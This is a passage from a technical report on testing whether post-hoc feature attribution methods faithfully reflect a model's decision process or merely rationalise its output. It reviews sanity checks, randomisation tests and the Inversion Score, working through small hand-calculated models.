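# Testing whether post-hoc explanations rationalise a model's output

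## What a feature attribution is and what it should show

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each feature of a model's input, that should show how much each feature contributed to the model's output. The features can be pixels of an X-ray, words of an email or entries on a loan form. The attributions in this report are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method, the explainer, computes after a trained model has produced its output. The scores may only pick out features that suit the output or correlate with it, although people tend to read them as an account of how the model got from input to output.

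A model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays might learn to rely on a tag printed on some hospital images. If the tag leads it to return "arthritis" but the explainer highlights a narrowed joint, a doctor would find nothing odd in the explanation, since arthritis does narrow the joint. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses this defective model as its motivating example; the highlighted joint is an invented detail.

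The same researchers deliberately built such models by planting a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training images of one class, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%. Attributions could pick out a visible signal such as the tag when the researchers already knew what to look for, but did worse with the blur. They also wrongly pointed to a planted signal in normal models. In an accompanying study with 200 participants, no type of explanation tested helped people spot the defect unless they had been told about the signal beforehand.

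In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, an April 2025 preprint, Tan, Wang and colleagues asked whether explainers reflect the model's decision process or rationalise a prediction by starting from the output. They named this failure explanatory inversion (roughly, an explanation that depends on what the output was and too little on how the model used the input) and proposed a way to score it. Inversion is a matter of degree, because every explainer has to use the output somewhere.

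### What an explainer receives and returns

An explainer needs a model f, one input x, and a single number to explain. For a classifier, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, defines that number as the score for one chosen class. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) likewise explains each class separately. Someone therefore has to choose a class first, and the natural choice is the one the model predicted, so the explainer starts with the model's answer.

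A feature attribution also needs a point of comparison. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution only relative to a baseline input x′. They argue that when people blame something on a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. The baseline represents the cause's absence. It is often an all-black picture for images and a row of zeros for tables. Some explainers instead use background data, a sample of ordinary inputs from which they fill in the features treated as missing.

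The choice of baseline changes the attribution. Sarpong and Commey use the model f(x) = x1 · x2 at the input (1, 1) as an example. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients, one of the methods described below, attributes 1/2 to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), it attributes 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second differs from the baseline. The model and its prediction are the same in both cases, and neither attribution is wrong.

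A feature attribution is a vector with one score per feature, positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. Many methods satisfy completeness, meaning the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output at the input x and at the baseline x′.

### Four ways to compute the scores

A model small enough to check by hand helps distinguish the methods. Let f(x) = (2x1 + x2)/3, a model that takes three features but does not use the third. Its output is 1 at the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 at the all-zero baseline. The calculations on this model were done for this reference.

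Occlusion is the simplest method. It replaces one feature with its baseline value, runs the model again and records the drop:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* by sliding a grey square over photographs and measuring the probability of the correct class. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and with the dog's ball still in view the top prediction became "tennis ball". In the small model, setting x1 to zero lowers the output from 1 to 1/3, setting x2 to zero lowers it to 2/3, and setting x3 to zero leaves it at 1. The scores are the decreases in output, (2/3, 1/3, 0).

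Occlusion removes each feature while all the others are still present. Shapley values, which come from the theory of how players should divide a joint payoff, average over the alternatives. One starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time in some order, and notes how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

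φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. For x1 there are four such sets, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and adding x1 to any of them raises the output by 2/3. The same sum gives 1/3 for x2 and 0 for x3, so the list is again (2/3, 1/3, 0).

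In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) combined three existing methods that used Shapley values with three other explainers in one framework, which they named SHAP. They proved that, for a given definition of v(S), only Shapley values meet three conditions together: the scores add up to the output, missing features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. Computing Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for all 2ᵈ sets of features, so in practice explainers use a sample of these sets.

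LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, replaces the model near x with a simpler one. It makes many copies of the input with randomly chosen features switched off, runs the model on each, gives more weight to the copies that stay close to x, and fits a surrogate g, usually a weighted sum of a few features. The surrogate is the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · [ f(z) − g(z′) ]² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, z′ records which of its features are on, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from x grows, and Ω(g) penalises complicated surrogates. The coefficients of g are the scores. If "off" means the baseline value, a weighted sum can match the small model exactly on every copy, and LIME too returns (2/3, 1/3, 0) as long as the penalty leaves room for two features. A limit of one feature would drop x2, which the model does use.

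Integrated Gradients relies on the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes. The gradient at the input alone can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At the input x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the whole rise. Their method therefore moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

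IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the small model, the gradient is (2/3, 1/3, 0) everywhere and each feature changes by 1, so the attributions are again (2/3, 1/3, 0).

This agreement makes the example a useful benchmark, but the agreement depends on the model being a plain weighted sum. Sundararajan and colleagues also consider f(x) = min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3), with an all-zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, which determines the output because it is the smaller value. Shapley values give 1/2 to each feature. Occlusion, by this report's calculation, gives 1 to each, because removing either one reduces the output to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the Integrated Gradients and Shapley results somewhat subjective.

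Background data can cause more trouble than the choice of method. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output when only the features in S are known, and knowing one feature can provide information about another. Suppose that in the background data x1 and x2 are independent and each equals 0 or 1 half the time, while x3 is always a copy of x1. The expected output of the small model is 1/2 when no features are known. Learning that x3 = 1 raises it to 5/6, because x1 must then be 1 as well. The Shapley formula then gives (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), so the feature that the model ignores scores as high as the two it uses. Lundberg and Lee also describe a common shortcut, which is to fill in missing features as though they were independent. This gives (1/3, 1/6, 0) instead. Both lists are this reference's own calculations.

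Specialists disagree about which of these two versions to prefer. Sarpong and Commey trace the dispute to two questions. The first is how the output would change if someone forced a feature to its reference value. The second is how the expected output changes once someone observes the feature. Some specialists hold that the second question confuses association with causation. Others reply that forcing features independently runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as x1 = 1 with x3 = 0 in the data just described. This is a real drawback, but the first question is still the relevant one for anyone who wants to know what affected the model's output, since changing x3 cannot change this model's output.

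### Faithful, or only convincing

The standard terms for this problem come from research on language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that earlier papers often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In the paper's example, a judge receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation, because the judge has no cue to distrust it.

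In the small model, an explainer that divided the output into three equal parts would return (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). These scores add up to 1, so they pass the completeness check, but they give x3 a third of the credit when it contributed nothing. The explainer computed them from the output alone, without using how the model combines its features. Even so, someone who expects all three features to matter may prefer them to (2/3, 1/3, 0).

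Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in testing faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already understand the model, so they can only judge whether the explanation seems reasonable. Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reflect nothing about how the model works.

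Experts can catch some bad models by reading explanations of their outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. A reader could reject the model because the explanation looked wrong. An explanation that looks right gives the reader no such reason to doubt the model, even if the explanation is unfaithful.

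The two properties reflect two uses of explanations. An explanation can give the causes of an output, or it can justify the output with considerations that support it, which can be sound even if they played no part in producing it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) lists justification and persuasion among the purposes for which people explain things, along with teaching and assigning blame. It treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, and its pursuit in AI as an ethical issue. A justification can be legitimate, as when a doctor wants to see the findings that support a diagnosis, but it becomes misleading when people take it for a record of what the model did.

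To make faithfulness measurable, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) break it into two conditions in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The scores must predict, within some tolerance, how the output changes when the input is changed (agreement), and training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs used in the test (validity). They argue that post-hoc methods cannot guarantee either condition, because ordinary training rewards correct predictions and does nothing to make the absence of a feature a meaningful state for the model. They have a stake in this claim, since they are presenting a model they trained to meet these conditions, but the argument does not depend on that model. It applies directly to occlusion and SHAP, which both rely on substituted values.

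Even for a two-feature model, there may be no attribution that matches the effect of every removal. In the earlier example of min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), removing x1 lowers the output by 1, removing x2 lowers it by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1. Additive scores would each have to be 1 and also sum to 1, which is impossible, so every additive attribution gets at least one of the three removals wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that an explanation loses information by simplifying the model, so someone can always find an input where the explanation and the model disagree. They recommend grading faithfulness by model, task and region of the input instead of declaring a method faithful or unfaithful. The field has not settled on such a grade. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes faithfulness as an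 open validation problem, in which different proxy measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

### When a person acts on the explanation

A developer who studies thousands of attributions can tolerate some bad ones, but someone who receives a single decision has only one explanation to rely on. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Chen, Subhash and colleagues, 2022) considers a loan applicant who wants to know what to change and a patient who wants to lower a cardiac risk. Both need a list without false positives, meaning that changing a listed feature should change the output. An applicant who trusted the list (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) might spend a year improving x3 and receive the same score.

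In medicine, the danger is that explanations lead people to trust a model they shouldn't. The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that heatmaps can highlight surgical staples, pen marks or traces of a particular scanner, and that they rarely separate what caused a prediction from what merely correlates with it. The reviewers think the risk is greatest when a heatmap happens to match clinical intuition, because the match can hide a fragile model. Sarpong and Commey add that people can deliberately build models whose explanations mislead.

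European law has begun to treat the difference as a matter of rights. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision came about that would allow her to understand and challenge it. The judgment, as the German data-protection site datenschutz notizen quotes it, refers to "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The court did not rule on feature attributions, but on a plain reading those words require faithfulness, and a list of factors that merely suited the refusal would not be enough. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, if the actual profiling result differed from the one the firm gave the customer, the firm has to explain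 how it obtained the actual result.

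## What it means for an explanation to be driven by the output

An explainer that divides the output into three equal parts is an obvious case of rationalisation. Most cases are less obvious, and a definition has to separate the ordinary use of the output from the fault. Tan and colleagues write the attributions a as

a = E(f(x), x)

where E is the explainer's internal procedure. In their Definition 4.1, explanatory inversion is maximal when the attributions do not vary with the input (‖∂a/∂x‖ ≈ 0) and minimal when they do not vary with the output (‖∂a/∂f(x)‖ ≈ 0). Here ∂a/∂x is the rate at which the scores change as the input changes, and the double bars give the overall size of that rate.

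### The trouble with varying only the output

Measuring how the attributions vary with the output, separately from the input, requires changing f(x) while holding x fixed. An ordinary trained model is deterministic, so it gives only one output for each x.

One reply is that E is a formula with two arguments, and anyone can differentiate a formula with respect to either argument, whether or not the combination ever occurs. But then the answer depends on how someone happens to write the formula. The explainer that splits the output equally gives each feature f(x)/3. Written this way it uses nothing but the output, and its inversion is maximal. In the small model f(x) = (2x1 + x2)/3, however, f(x)/3 equals (2x1 + x2)/9. Written that way, the formula does not contain the output at all and the inversion is minimal, although the scores are identical for every input. The same trick makes a good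 explanation look bad. The correct score for x1 is 2x1/3, which also equals f(x) − x2/3, and that expression rises one for one with the output. (These calculations, and all the others on the small model in this section, are this reference's own.)

How fast an explanation changes with the input is not a reliable sign of inversion either. An explainer that always returns (1, 0, 0) varies with neither the input nor the output, so its inversion is both maximal and minimal. The small model's plain gradient is (2/3, 1/3, 0) at every input, so it also varies with neither, yet it describes the model's weights correctly. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues try to prove that their Inversion Score tracks their definition of inversion, but they conclude that a larger ‖∂a/∂x‖ means more inversion, which contradicts that definition.

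The formula E(f(x), x) leaves out the model. SHAP, LIME, occlusion and Integrated Gradients all use the model's behaviour at other inputs, so their scores depend on more than one input and its output. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) writes an attribution as Φ(f, x, y; λ), where f is the model, x is the input, y is the class whose score is being explained, and λ is the explainer's settings. With the settings fixed, this notation distinguishes three changes a tester can make: changing the input while keeping the output the same, explaining a different class, and altering the model.

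### Two explainers with known faults

Two artificial explainers help show what each change can reveal. The constant explainer returns (1, 0, 0) whatever the input, class or model. The output-splitting explainer divides f(x) equally among the three features. Both are useless as explanations, but only the output-splitting one uses the output. The table compares them with the exact attribution, which is each feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the all-zero baseline.

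| Change | Output | Exact attribution | Output-splitting | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: f(x) = (2x1 + x2)/3 at (1, 1, 1) | 1 | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Move the input to (0.5, 2, 1) | 1 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Explain a second class with score g(x) = (x2 + 2x3)/3 | 1 | (0, 1/3, 2/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Swap the weights: f(x) = (x1 + 2x2)/3 | 1 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1, 0, 0) |
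| Add 5 to every output of f | 6 | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | (2, 2, 2) | (1, 0, 0) |

### Changing the input while the output stays the same

Moving from (1, 1, 1) to (0.5, 2, 1) leaves the output at (2 × 0.5 + 2)/3 = 1, but the contribution of x1 falls from 2/3 to 1/3 and that of x2 rises from 1/3 to 2/3. The exact attribution reflects this change, but the output-splitting explainer cannot, because it uses only the output, which is 1 at both points. The same is true of any explainer that uses only the output. If an explainer's scores change in this fixed-output test, it has used something other than the output.

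A faithful explainer can give the same attribution for two different inputs. For example, changing x3 from 1 to 5 also leaves the output at 1, and the right attribution is still (2/3, 1/3, 0). The tester therefore needs two inputs at which the features' contributions differ. The tester can confirm this by running the model, without access to its formula. Setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 2/3 at the first input and by 1/3 at (0.5, 2, 1).

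The plain gradient is also unchanged, since the weights are the same at both inputs. That does not make it output-driven, because it measures how fast the output would change, and that rate has not changed. The fixed-output test suits explainers that report contributions relative to a baseline, such as occlusion, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, and LIME when "off" means the baseline value.

In a large network, finding suitable pairs of inputs requires a search. Small steps at right angles to the gradient keep the output nearly constant. In the small model, the gradient is (2/3, 1/3, 0) and the step is (−0.5, 1, 0), so their dot product is zero. The score has to stay the same, not just the predicted class. If a classifier still predicts "arthritis" but its score drops from 0.95 to 0.60, the output-splitting explainer will return different numbers and pass the test. The new input should also resemble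 the model's training data, or the test will show only how the model handles unusual inputs.

Passing the test is weak evidence. An explainer that returned random numbers would give different explanations for the two inputs, so it would pass unless the tester also checked the direction and size of the change.

### Changing the class

An image classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. If someone asks for an explanation of "dog" instead of "cat", the picture and the model stay the same and only the output being explained changes. This is the closest practical equivalent to varying the output while keeping the input fixed, and a faithful explainer generally has to give a different explanation for each class. In the table, the model bases the second class on x2 and x3, so the exact attribution shifts to those features. The output-splitting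 explainer returns the same list for both classes because both have a score of 1.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) used a random-logit test to check whether heatmaps depend on the output they are meant to explain. For each of 200 images, they computed one heatmap for the correct class and another for a randomly chosen class. They compared the two using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones. They treated an unchanged heatmap as evidence against the explainer.

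The study focused mainly on modified backpropagation, a family of methods that pass a relevance score backwards through the network, layer by layer, using altered rules in place of the ordinary gradient. The family includes Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back. For most of the family, the similarity was very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8, including DeepLIFT, the only modified method that passed. In one case, a common variant of LRP produced nearly the same heatmap for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

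Sixt and colleagues also showed that this happens because several of these methods pass back only positive relevance. This amounts to multiplying a starting vector for the chosen class by one matrix per layer, each with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which sends every starting vector in the same direction. This can happen within a few layers. In a two-feature example, every layer has the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and two classes start from (1, 0) and (0, 1). After five layers, these vectors have become (0.50016, 0.49984) and (0.49984, 0.50016). A heatmap shows only relative sizes, so the heatmaps for the two classes would look the same.

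DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because its rule lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. Without that mixing, DeepLIFT converged as well. Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason, since setting negative values to zero makes its backward pass nonlinear.

These failures are the reverse of explanatory inversion because the heatmaps depend too little on the output. By Definition 4.1, a heatmap that does not vary with the output has the least possible inversion. Sixt and colleagues' standard is better here, because a heatmap that would be the same for "cat" and "dog" cannot show why the model favours one over the other. They add that the fault may matter less in some applications, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local low-level features are enough to predict the disease and there is little conflicting evidence. They suggest that the problem went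 unnoticed partly because standard image datasets show one kind of object per picture, and partly because people can blame the network when an explanation looks odd.

Tan and colleagues tested occlusion, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods do not have this convergence problem, because the first three only run the model and Integrated Gradients uses the model's true gradient. They can still depend too heavily on the chosen class. This fault is called label leakage, and it occurs when the explanation makes the class look more likely than the full input does.

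Different heatmaps for different classes do not prove that either heatmap is right. Contrastive LRP subtracts a heatmap for all the other classes from the heatmap for the chosen one, which makes the result more class-sensitive, but Sixt and colleagues found that the underlying convergence remained. Discarding signs can also mislead a tester. If a two-class model gives the second class a score of 1 − f(x), the exact attribution for that class at (1, 1, 1) is (−2/3, −1/3, 0), which is the first class's attribution with the signs reversed. The absolute values are the same for both classes, so a tester who compared only those would see a faithful explainer seem to ignore the class.

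### Changing the model

Changing the model can separate its output from how it produced that output. Swapping the two weights in the small model swaps the contributions but leaves the input and output unchanged. The exact attribution reflects the swap, but neither artificial explainer does. Adding 5 to every output raises the output to 6 but leaves its difference from the baseline at 1 and every feature's contribution unchanged. The exact attribution stays the same, while the output-splitting explainer's attribution changes to (2, 2, 2), which distinguishes it from the constant explainer. If the output-splitting explainer subtracted the baseline output before splitting, it would pass this check but still fail the swap test.

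In a large network, adding a constant to one logit is just as easy, but rearranging what the features do without changing the output is harder. Researchers have mostly taken a blunter approach and replaced the trained weights with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the standard version of this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They reasoned that a model's weights hold what it has learned, so a method cannot help anyone debug the model if its saliency maps (feature attributions drawn as pictures) stay the same when the weights become random.

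In the main version of the check, they randomised the layers cumulatively, starting with the one nearest the output, and computed new maps at each step. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the rest intact. They randomised Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, in 17 steps, and also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared the maps using SSIM, rank correlation and a measure based on the edges in the pictures.

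Plain gradients changed as the researchers randomised the network's layers, and so did GradCAM, which locates important regions from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM showed no change, however many layers were random. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the values. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomised, and rank correlation on absolute values stayed high. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues explained that a method which multiplies the gradient by the input will reproduce the shape of the input even when the gradient is meaningless.

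The researchers also shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. On new images, the memorising network did no better than chance. The Gradients and GradCAM maps again changed substantially, while Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation of a scan is the same after training on these, it does not depend on the relation between scan and diagnosis.

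"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no model and no training, and some of them looked strikingly similar. The constant explainer's output also doesn't depend on the model, but (1, 0, 0) is harder to mistake for insight than the outline of a bird, which looks like a reason for the answer "bird".

Sixt and colleagues repeated the weight check, and the methods that had failed the random-logit test failed it too. They also found that a bug in the original code for Guided Backpropagation had kept its maps identical even when the early layers became random. After they corrected the bug, the maps still did not respond to the last layer. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) surveyed eight methods and likewise found that DeepLIFT and every method that leaves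 the gradients unmodified are sensitive to random weights.

The check can miss output-driven explanations because random weights change the output as well as the way the model reaches it, so an explainer can respond to the new weights through the output alone. For example, an explainer might assign the whole output to x1 if the output is above 0.5 and to x3 otherwise. If random weights lowered the output from 1 to 0.2, its scores would go from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0.2). The explainer would seem sensitive to the model although it uses only the output, which the weight swap would reveal.

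### Objections to the randomisation checks

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) recounts an early objection from Sundararajan and Taly, who showed that Integrated Gradients passes the check when the comparison uses signed scores. The original results already suggested this, so the objection counts more against the visual comparison and the use of absolute values than against the check itself.

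A second objection was that the choice of task can produce the failure. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it and both be right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call this confounding, because the task determines both what the trained model learns and which images the tester uses. They designed tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's. In one, each image showed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both photographs in an untrained one.

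This shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. It does not refute Sixt and colleagues' criticism, which concerns the later layers and the chosen class. The maps may reflect differences in the early layers, since a network trained on a new task can differ from a random one there too. Yona and Greenfeld accept that explanations must depend on the model, but they argue that this requirement may be too weak to tell existing methods apart once the tester chooses the task carefully.

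Binder and colleagues made the most damaging objection, which is that noise gets the best marks. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of matching patches in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. The check then records a large change, which counts as a success. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so part of their good showing may come from the noise and not from any sensitivity to the weights.

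They also argue that randomising from the top leaves much of the model in place. If a feature does not affect the output of the lower layers, it cannot affect anything built on top of them, so a faithful explainer should still give it zero. Suppose the small model has a lower layer that computes 2x1 + x2 and a top layer that multiplies the result by 1/3. Randomising the top layer might replace 1/3 with −0.2. The exact attribution at (1, 1, 1) then changes from (2/3, 1/3, 0) to (−0.4, −0.2, 0). In absolute values, rescaled so that the largest is 1, both lists are (1, 1/2, 0), so a perfect explainer would fail the test. In real networks the effect is partial. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a network with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged, and found that the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated.

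Binder and colleagues also compared the check with an occlusion test on 1,000 photographs and three networks. They blurred the highest-scoring patches of each photograph and recorded how far the model's score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient methods, the opposite of the ranking by random weights. Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in this result. The result is also a weaker defence of these methods than it appears, because a method that highlights the main object regardless of class will do well on photographs with only one object. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) supports this reading with a theory that Guided Backpropagation partly recovers the input image, and extends the account to LRP. The researchers' interest in LRP does not affect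 the noise argument, which is mathematical. Binder and colleagues conclude that random weights can show whether an explanation depends on the model at all, but cannot rank two methods that both pass.

### Revised checks and current use

Hedström and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that critique, proposed two repairs. Their Smooth version averages the maps over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and randomises the network from the bottom up. Averaging made the gradient methods look worse and narrowed the largest gap in SSIM between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise had inflated the differences between methods, but most of the difference remained after averaging.

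The Efficient version does away with similarity measures. It randomises the whole network and computes

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

where ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, e is the original map and ê is the map for the random network. A positive q means that the map has become more disordered, which is what the researchers expect of a faithful explainer, since a random network's output carries less information. This is a reasonable expectation for image classifiers but not a general rule. If random weights turned the exact attribution of the small model from (2/3, 1/3, 0) into (0.9, −0.4, 0.2), a histogram with three bins would hold one score per bin both times, and q would be zero.

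The rankings changed considerably between the original and Efficient versions, and Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient methods. Purely random maps ranked lower than before, as they should, though not always last. The researchers also scored each version of the test from 0 to 1 on whether it tolerates minor disturbances and reacts to major ones. The new versions usually scored higher than the original, but all the scores lay between about 0.52 and 0.74. Every explainer they examined showed some change when the weights became random, so all passed the yes-or-no form of the check. This is consistent with the earlier failures, which came from maps that changed very little, or did not change when only the last layers were random.

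The checks are still in use. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluation metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, including one for randomising the weights and one for randomising the data. The review classes both as interventions on the model, which help compare methods but cannot show whether a particular explanation is good in the setting where someone uses it. The fixed-output test and a change of class do not alter the model, so they can be run on the explanation that a patient or loan applicant receives.

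People also still read too much into a passed randomisation check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier with built-in explanations. It reports that randomising the model's weights substantially changes its maps, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The check supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights. Adding noise to a map would also have changed it.

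### Which dependence is the fault

Attributions have to depend on the output in some ways. They must concern the class being asked about, and completeness ties their sum to that class's score. If both weights of the small model double, the output at (1, 1, 1) rises to 2 and the correct attribution becomes (4/3, 2/3, 0). A correlation between attributions and the output is therefore no evidence of rationalisation. This matters for any measure that treats such a correlation as reliance on the output, including the R in the Inversion Score.

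The fault lies in attributions for which the output is sufficient. An explainer is fully output-driven if its scores have the form

a = h(y, f_y(x))

where y is the class, f_y(x) is the model's score for it and h is any fixed rule. Two cases with the same class and the same score then get the same explanation, however differently the model arrived at them. This version avoids the difficulty in Definition 4.1, because nobody has to vary the output while holding everything else fixed. The tester holds the class and the score fixed and changes the contributions, either through the input or through the weights.

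An explanation can also be partly driven by the output. An explainer that averaged the exact attribution with the output-splitting one would return (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) at (1, 1, 1) and (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) at (0.5, 2, 1). Its scores for x1 and x2 each change by 1/6, half as much as the exact scores, which change by 1/3. Calculating that fraction requires knowing how much the scores should change. This is easy for a weighted sum, but for a model such as min(x1, x2), where reasonable methods give different attributions even for a single input, the tester has to choose a standard first.

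## Computing the Inversion Score

A deterministic model's output can't change unless its input does, so Tan and colleagues change the input one feature at a time and record how the output and the attributions respond. From these records they compute R, for reliance on outputs, and F, for faithfulness. They combine the two into the Inversion Score (IS), where lower is better. The calculations on small models in this section were done for this report.

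### From perturbations to a score

To compute R, the tester nudges feature i, runs the model and the explainer again, and records the change in the output, Δf, and the change in that feature's score, Δaᵢ. A correlation needs several such pairs, so the tester repeats the step with nudges of different sizes. The average of the correlations over all d features is the alignment score:

A = (1/d) Σ corr(Δaᵢ, Δf)

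The correlation is 1 if a feature's score always rises in proportion to the output, −1 if it always falls in proportion as the output rises, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. In the paper's main text, R is this average, so attributions that move with the output count as relying on it.

In the running example, f(x) = (2x1 + x2)/3, nudging x1 by −0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 changes the output by −0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The exact score for x1 is 2x1/3, which changes by the same amounts, so the correlation is 1. It is also 1 for x2. Nudging x3 changes neither the output nor the score of x3, so the correlation is undefined, because its formula divides by the spread of each quantity. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, also state that both quantities must vary for a related measure. Computing R therefore requires a convention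 for undefined correlations. If they count as zero, the exact attribution has R = (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3.

The gap also occurs outside toy models. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, changes its output in steps, so a small change to the input can easily leave the output the same.

To compute F, the tester masks each feature in turn, which in the running example means setting it to zero. The tester then multiplies the size of the resulting output change by the feature's score and adds up the products:

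F = Σ aᵢ · |f(x) − f(x with feature i masked)|

The reasoning is that a feature with a high score ought to matter when it goes missing. For the exact attribution, F = 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. The two quantities then go into one formula:

IS = √( (R² + (1 − F)²) / 2 )

The ideal is R = 0 and F = 1. On a plot of R against F, IS is the distance from that point, divided by √2 so that IS ranges from 0 to 1 whenever R and F do.

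For SHAP applied to a random forest, Tan and colleagues report R = 8.7%, F = 67.3% and IS = 24.0%. The formula's two terms are R² = 0.0076 and (1 − F)² = 0.1069. Half their sum is 0.0572, and its square root is 23.9%. Rounding in R and F can explain the 0.1-point difference from the reported IS. The (1 − F)² term makes up about 93% of the sum. If R, the reliance on outputs, were zero, IS would still be 23.1%, so in this case the score depends almost entirely on F.

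### Scoring explainers with known faults

A sound score should rank the exact attribution ahead of the constant and output-splitting explainers.

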